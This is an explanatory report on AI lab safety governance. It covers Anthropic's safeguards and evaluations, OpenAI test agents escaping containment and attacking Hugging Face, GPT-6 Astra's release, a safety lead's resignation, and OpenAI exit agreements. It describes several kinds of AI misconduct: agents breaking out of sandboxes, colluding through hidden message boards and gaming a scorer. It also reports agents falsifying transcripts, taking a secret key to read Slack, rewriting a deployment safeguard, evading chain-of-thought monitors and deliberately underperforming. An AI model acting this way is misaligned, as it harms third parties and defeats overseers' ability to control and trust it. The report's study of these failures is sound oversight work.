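#### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

The clearest contrast is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 alongside the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It applied its stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, to Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 on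 the ordinary ones.

Anthropic set out its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. It would restrict who could use a model with fewer protections, use automated filters to catch dangerous requests and answers in real time, search conversations afterwards for misuse, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Separate security measures would make the model harder to steal. On 14 May 2025, the month of the release, the company narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders in general. It had previously excluded only those working under a state's influence. The change meaningfully weakened the standard, though Anthropic described it as minor.

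Even so, the precaution gave evaluators much less to object to. It could block some legitimate requests in biology, but that is a less serious mistake than releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards.

### The evidence in later cards

Later in 2026, Anthropic still drew on staff opinion, along with other evidence. Its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes internal survey results in the evidence on autonomy. In June, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also cited outside testing by METR that was consistent with its own conclusion.

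By then Anthropic had changed the threshold. Since February it had been whether AI was doubling the pace of progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate would take one. This is closer to the danger METR described, but a survey about replacing junior staff is only indirect evidence of whether the threshold has been met, because AI could double the speed of researchers' work without being able to replace them.

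In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the new threshold. It compared the model's research abilities to those of Mythos 5 and said Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. It also noted that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already assessed as very low. Comparisons like these save work and are often sensible, but they repeat any error in the earlier assessment.

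In biology, Anthropic can measure what people achieve with a model instead of asking how capable they think it is. For Opus 4.6, it had PhD-level experts use the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, then counted critical failures using a rubric designed by the consultancy Deloitte. The protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously said that fewer than 4.5 would be an important warning, but it lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts, which made it easier to rule out the capability threshold. The result would have passed under either figure. One weakness of the trial is that participants had three days, compared with four in the Opus 4.5 version.

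Assessing biological risk still requires judgement, despite better measurements. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 remained below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

### Reporting a breach of the policy

An employee who thought the survey could not justify ruling out the capability threshold had several people to tell. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team reviews and criticises the capability findings before the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the decision. Both of them received the team's criticism of the Opus 4.6 findings, so the company had built some internal dissent into the process.

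The more formal route is a report of noncompliance. The policy that applied to Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible breaches, and it called for the officer to update the board on substantial cases. Reports about the officer's own conduct were to go to members of the board, which matters because the officer is one of the two people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

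According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Anthropic uses an outside service, NAVEX, for anonymous reports. The channel appears to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as employees. AIWI stressed that the procedure covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct and violations of law fall under policies that Anthropic had not published.

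The procedure would not have helped much with the survey, because for Opus 4.6 Anthropic had not specified how many positive answers would count against a rule-out. A critic could have argued that the evidence was poor, but would have struggled to name a rule the company had broken. In March 2026 Anthropic announced an updated procedure with more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An employee who doubted the evidence could at least ask without accusing anyone.

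Anthropic found the breaches disclosed on its policy page in its own 2024 review, and it attributed none of them to a staff report. Besides the gaps in elicitation described earlier, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update. It judged that all of these posed minimal risk.

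#### Version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, regular Risk Reports and rules for external review of those reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Risk Reports go further than system cards because Anthropic must assess the overall risk and give its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. If those reasons rest partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what already exists, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

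The new version also moved away from fixed promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, expected some people to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments". With fewer fixed rules, staff have fewer clear breaches to report. But they can criticise the reasoning in a Risk Report, and a weak survey is easier to challenge as poor reasoning than as a breach of a rule.

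Their criticism can also lead to an external review. The Trust receives it with each Risk Report, and since April 2026 has been able to request such a review and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

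## OpenAI employees' warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Under Anthropic's procedure, criticism of the Opus 4.6 evidence went to the company's decision-makers. At OpenAI, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not adequately monitoring its most advanced models during testing, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do and to make sure they stayed inside their controlled environments. Months after the warning, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

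According to employees cited in Enikos' *OpenAI*, a Greek news report on the Times article, executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on schedule. The employees also say OpenAI added no safety protocols at the time. Without the wording of the reply, it is hard to tell whether executives rejected the request or put it off until after a release. Emails leave a record, so a court could establish what both sides wrote.

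Employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. This does not show that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails. Independent security researchers made a similar complaint. They had found weaknesses that could have exposed employees' internal messages and users' private chats, and said OpenAI did not take their first warnings seriously enough.

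### The attack and its discovery

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, using tools and carrying out long tasks on their own. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

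The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, on terms that let the company redact non-public information. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that could not be completed as designed, so they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI described the agents as trying to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

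OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff discovered the company's connection to the intrusion on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended. By then Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI, according to The Decoder.

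### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports the employees' complaint about monitoring. The company had long used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning, known as chain of thought. But OpenAI wrote that it had focused these monitors on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research work such as training and evaluation. Fortune (2026) judged the monitoring inadequate because it had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

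People at OpenAI saw several signs of trouble before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

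A second alert came on 5 July. This time the responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the next day the agents were communicating through a new message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the agents had a message board, or understand how much the communication mattered. The internal team had seen the message board about six weeks earlier. The company conceded that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on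 them.

### Would acting on the emails have prevented the attack?

Better monitoring would have prevented the attack only if it had raised the alarm in time and somebody had then stopped the evaluation. There is fairly good evidence that the alarm would have come in time. OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

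A monitor could also have found plenty of warning signs in the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, and OpenAI found its models "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer. Monitoring would also have been compatible with the purpose of the tests, because a monitor that only alerts staff need not lower a model's score the way a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions can.

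OpenAI made the estimate of a day's warning itself, after learning what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not examine the company's investigation process or planned fixes, so their work does not independently check the estimate.

It is also unclear how far OpenAI could have trusted the records. The outside investigators found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, making it appear that the agents had run a different command. The investigators saw only small-scale falsification. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both findings could be true if the monitors use a separate record, but an outsider can't confirm that they do.

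The second condition is more doubtful. On 27 June the existing tools raised an alarm, the staff investigated, and the evaluation continued. More monitoring might have produced more alerts for the same people to judge in the same way. But an alert showing an agent's plan to break into another company would have been much harder to dismiss than one about unusual network traffic.

OpenAI could also have reduced the risk without watching the July tests more closely, by removing the tasks that no model had ever answered correctly. These made up 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have taken away much of the reason to cheat. When OpenAI reviewed old training records, it also found that models had sometimes earned rewards for breaking out of their assigned limits. Cheating had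 become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. If the employees' warning had led OpenAI to monitor training as well, it might have noticed this before July.

The research model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a release date does not directly explain why OpenAI tested it without adequate monitoring. A release date may be an indirect explanation if executives had put off building a monitoring system that would have covered all the models, but the published accounts don't establish that.

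If OpenAI had acted on the emails, it would probably have had a good chance of stopping the attack, though the result would have depended on whoever answered the alert. There is a stronger case that OpenAI would have found out sooner. Even a monitor that missed the preparations might have caught some of the roughly 700 agents during the attack, which would have spared Hugging Face several days of not knowing who had attacked it.

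### A warning that reached executives

The two employees' emails reached people senior enough to answer for the testing schedule. By the employees' account, those people did not dispute that monitoring was inadequate, but gave the release schedule as the reason for continuing. Two years earlier, a member of the preparedness team who warned OpenAI's leaders about GPT-4o's short testing period at least got a fallback plan.

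The employees had warned that a failure might go unnoticed, though they had not predicted that hundreds of agents would attack another company. OpenAI could have checked whether monitoring covered its evaluations without knowing what form a failure would take. In the executives' defense, staff at a large AI company raise many concerns, most of which are never vindicated by a disaster, and the Times had reason to look for the emails that turned out to be right.

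The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold, so the employees might have had no clear provision to cite for a less capable model. Before July, they also couldn't point to anyone outside the company who had been harmed. They could have gone to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but they would have had to ask it to overrule executives about harm that had not yet happened.

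OpenAI's most severe automated alerts now page staff at any hour. If the responders can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The 30 minutes start with a page from the monitoring system, so an employee who emails an executive about a blind spot in the monitors doesn't trigger a pause.

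OpenAI also did not disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards transparency even when unsure how significant an incident was.

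### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first lawsuit by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with up to 100 parties the state has yet to name.

The state's first claim is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models and by allowing its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public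 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare and unexpected combination of events. The employees' emails could help to show that executives knew about the weakness in monitoring, though not that they expected this attack.

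The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face informed it. In its report, OpenAI wrote that its staff found the link through an internal investigation and then contacted Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI discovered the attack days after it happened.

According to the state, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Losing control of an agent could mean anything from a minor escape to an intrusion like the one in July, so the count is a poor guide to severity. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details that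 would help establish how serious the incidents were.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but an order about how OpenAI may test its models would probably matter more to a company of its size than the penalty.

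OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. Those disclosures support Pusateri's point about the industry but don't address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported the filing.

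The complaint's introduction quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Their warning is a general forecast and not testimony about how OpenAI monitored its tests. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Plaintiffs can use the first law's ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes, so SB 53 could still come into the case, but the state could win on misleading statements or nuisance without it.

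Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Under the state's first claim, an employee could report poor monitoring as a possible legal violation even if no law required OpenAI to monitor a particular test. She could report that the company had assured the public of constant oversight while its staff were telling executives that the oversight was inadequate.

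## GPT-6 Astra and the resignation of the lead author of its safety report

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than two months after the Hugging Face attack. Astra was not involved in the attack. It was the most capable model OpenAI had released widely, and the first it placed at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI argued that its new safeguards made the release safe enough. A month later David Robinson, who had overseen the writing of the company's safety reports, announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned because OpenAI's culture was broken.

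### The case for release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them. It can also reach the threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. In early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra had.

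The evidence for that was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that version, Astra clearly beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. One working attack shows that a model has an ability, so OpenAI did not face the difficulty of ruling one out, which requires proving a negative.

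It was harder to show that the safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI's framework requires at the Critical level both during development and before release. The company considered two ways Astra might cause severe harm. Someone might use it for an attack, or it might attack something without being told to, as the agents in July had done.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, and it held back a larger training run for future versions until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it also encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all of Astra's work with tools, and required alignment tests before staff could use a new version. (A model is aligned if it does what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking.)

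For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous cyber requests, added automated filters to catch those that got through, and set stricter limits for accounts that looked risky. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A separate monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned users that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

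The main evidence that Astra would behave well was a set of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak requests for cyber help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

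The planted-target test used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the July incident. OpenAI hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. For the coding tasks, OpenAI replayed its staff's past work up to the last step, let each model continue in a simulation, and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour.

These are large improvements, but Sol is a weak baseline because it took part in the Hugging Face attack. A comparison with an earlier model also can't show whether the remaining risk is small enough. About one in twelve jailbreak requests got past Astra's own refusals, so the filters had to catch them. Some of the 34 flagged cases would alarm most employers. In one, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked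 the deployment of unreviewed code.

On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's account of these limits. It wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", which is the distinction between observing no success and ruling it out. It also noted that the planted-target test covered only two services. The launch-day card contained the same zero results with less warning about these limits.

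### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI also admitted that Astra's monitorability, the degree to which people can detect what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning, was lower than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

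OpenAI released Astra anyway because the alignment tests showed that it was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. The company regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. It also expected that many highly destructive actions would be obvious to a monitor with access only to the model's actions. This argument is reasonable up to a point, since a well-behaved model that is harder to read may well be safer than a badly behaved one that is easy to read.

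However, the evidence on alignment partly depends on how well the model can be monitored. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. If Astra reveals less misbehaviour in its reasoning, the monitor may raise fewer flags even if the model behaves no better. This could explain some of the fall from 73 flags to 34. The planted-target and automated-reviewer tests are less affected by this problem because testers could count what the model did.

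Those tests have a different weakness, which is that a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that the awareness the models wrote down does not explain the whole improvement.

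OpenAI expected that if monitorability kept falling like this, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It was fairly sure that Astra's architecture had not caused the model's greater control over its written reasoning. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending its design until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

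### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulations that resembled the July evaluations. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models generated all the responses, so Astra could not reach a real system.

When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against simulated targets outside its task, including open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

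OpenAI's planted-target test had found no attacks, but a test with a different set-up did. The fall from 12% to 0.4% is encouraging, but it depends on whoever writes the instructions foreseeing the problem.

The institute cautioned that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If Astra attacked only targets that it correctly believed were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before overstepping in real incidents, so Astra might make the same mistake. The institute was running further experiments to find out. It also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found no cases.

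Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days, and could see its reasoning in bulk for only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples. Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because of this awareness and the short testing period.

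OpenAI printed that caveat, and the British results, in its system card. An employee who thought the release was a mistake could have found most of the grounds for saying so in that public document. thezvi wrote that the card was "screaming that things are horribly wrong". The dispute over Astra was mainly about whether the published evidence justified releasing it, and much less about hidden test results.

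### Robinson's objections

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. In his essay, as quoted by thezvi, he wrote that he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. According to thezvi, he was also the lead writer of the Astra card. He therefore knew a great deal about how OpenAI turned test results into public claims, but had less direct knowledge of the engineering. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as the link between the technical teams and informed readers outside, not a programmer or data scientist.

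Most of Robinson's complaints are about how OpenAI works and would apply to any of its recent models. One is about "iterative deployment", the company's name for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

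He also thought the company lacked people who knew how to run dangerous technology. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft fly safely, preventing nuclear meltdowns or keeping the financial system stable. Robinson told NPR that if an aircraft mechanic has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, other checks keep the mistake from causing a disaster (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He said AI companies did not yet have that kind of infrastructure, and that governments could require it.

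He blamed part of this on overconfidence. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. According to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), he also said in his New York Times interview with Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while it continued to train and release them.

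That last charge fits Astra fairly well. OpenAI warned that the model had reached the Critical threshold and that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released it two days after the first of these announcements. But the framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, and Robinson had led its drafting. His objection therefore goes beyond whether OpenAI broke its rules. He may have come to think that a company with this culture could not be trusted to apply them, or that the rules themselves allowed too much.

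Robinson came closest to criticising specific evaluations when he told Klein that alignment is a science problem rather than an engineering problem, because "we don't know how" to solve it. In the essay, he called for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices "when we aren't looking". If he is right, more tests of the kind OpenAI ran on Astra would not be enough, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently outside it. Apollo's caveat supports this point. But journalists did not report Robinson claiming that a particular Astra result was wrong, or that OpenAI had left any result out of the card.

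His two proposals also address different dangers. Aviation-style redundancy would help with human mistakes, such as the missed alerts before the Hugging Face attack, but it would help less with a model that can defeat several safeguards at once. Redundancy works best when each layer can fail without weakening the next. In OpenAI's case for Astra, some of the evidence that the model was aligned came from a monitor that read the model's reasoning. If that reasoning poorly reflects what the model is doing, both the monitor and the evidence of alignment become less reliable.

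thezvi argued that even the culture Robinson wanted would be insufficient for much more capable AI, and described his worries as mundane. That description is only partly fair. Robinson told NPR that attacks on power, water and other essential systems were a nearer danger, but that what worried him most was a system which pursued its own aims and which people could not easily shut down. He thought this was still some way off.

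Robinson considered staying to press for changes, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, but his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had little time for larger reforms. He concluded that some of the incentive to be careful had to come from outside. He had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention but insisted that the decision to speak was his own.

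OpenAI had also just reorganised the work he was describing, disbanding its Preparedness team in August, the month before the Astra release, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. The company said other teams were continuing its work. The change might have spread safety work more widely through the company, but it removed a single group that was responsible for assessing these risks and had gone to OpenAI's leaders about GPT-4o.

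### The argument over gradual release

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed with much of the criticism. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, he called Robinson's central point, that AI companies had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields, "substantial and correct". He described Robinson as a sober and thoughtful person who arrived with no fixed opinions about human extinction. But Achiam presented the problem as recent and did not say that OpenAI's culture was broken. He thought practices that had worked a year earlier, for 2025 models, could no longer prevent serious incidents, and that every organisation had to improve.

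An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended iterative deployment as "a massive success". He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people know this because companies released earlier models and learned from them. His argument has some merit, because users find problems that no test designer thought of, and a company that kept its models secret until they were very powerful would have less experience of how they fail.

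Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he regretted helping to spread the idea. He accepted that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about when this speeds up sales but not learning. After roon replied, Brundage narrowed his regret further, saying that he didn't object to getting some real-world experience and that his complaint was about "giving license to sloppiness".

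Brundage's test is useful for assessing Astra. OpenAI knew before the launch that monitorability had fallen. It was studying the cause in its own laboratories, so it did not need millions of users to learn about that flaw. Wider use might still show how often Astra oversteps in ordinary work, and OpenAI extended its monitoring to outside users partly to find out. But Astra's reasoning is harder to read, which makes overstepping harder to measure.

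The Hugging Face attack, which Robinson cited, supports his wider complaint about trial and error much better than it supports the case against gradual release. OpenAI was learning the limits of its containment when that containment failed. Slower public releases would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during internal testing and mostly involved a prototype.

In the company's official reply, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said OpenAI was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", Gulf News reported. He also pointed to stronger security in testing, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring, but did not address the argument about expertise.

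### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, five days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception. OpenAI released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

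The two decisions are consistent. OpenAI had accepted weaker monitoring in GPT-6 Astra because the model did better than Sol on alignment tests. It could not make the same argument for GPT-6.1 Astra, which had poor alignment results. Weak monitoring is particularly bad when a model is deceptive, because that is when monitors matter most.

The cancellation is strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI uses its evaluations only to justify releases. Staff tested a finished or nearly finished flagship model, and the company cancelled its planned launch because the results were bad. The cancellation also supports Pusateri's statement.

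The cancellation is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do this regularly. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and another model ready for the following day, so it gave up less than a company with nothing else to sell would have. It was also under unusual scrutiny after the summer's incidents. And OpenAI relied on a clear alignment failure, so it remains uncertain how it would respond to an ambiguous result of the kind Apollo described. Robinson evidently did not think the cancellation answered his criticism, since he published the essay anyway.

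In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a further decline in monitorability. Poor alignment results had stopped its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more awareness of being evaluated and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and, for the first time in a publicly released model, High for AI self-improvement. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

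## OpenAI's exit agreements and public warnings by current and former staff

Robinson could criticise OpenAI under his own name when he left in 2026. Until May 2024, a departing employee who did that risked losing equity probably worth millions of dollars.

### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested over time, so employees had to stay long enough to keep it. Start-up workers often accept a lower salary for the chance that such equity will one day be worth a great deal, according to Business Insider. OpenAI gave departing employees a general release to sign that waived their legal claims against the company and included a non-disparagement clause.

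On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted by Willison). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Vox then published leaked company documents in an article reposted by North County Cruisers. It reported that departing employees had 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity, and that OpenAI gave some of them only seven days to decide.

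To enforce an ordinary non-disparagement clause, a company usually has to take the former employee to court. OpenAI could instead threaten to withhold something it already controlled. The secrecy term also hid the reason for former employees' silence. When senior safety researchers left in May 2024, outsiders wondered whether OpenAI had forced them out or they were protesting some secret project. "No one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking," Piper wrote, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. An outsider could easily have concluded that former employees had no complaints.

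Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and put more time and money into guarding against AI's risks. By his account, Altman claimed to agree but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, The New York Times reported. He was ready to lose this equity, which was almost all of his wealth.

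Few people would pay that much to stay free to criticize a former employer. Kokotajlo had an unusually strong reason to do so, because he thought there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. An evaluator who merely thought that a test had been too short would have had a much weaker reason. The agreements therefore probably suppressed modest, technical criticism more than warnings of catastrophe.

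### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision allowing this should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. The documents leaked to Vox included incorporation papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023, and they gave the company almost unlimited power to take equity back, according to Business Insider. He may not have read those passages, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

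On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to stop enforcing existing ones. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. On these terms, Kokotajlo should have kept his $1.7 million.

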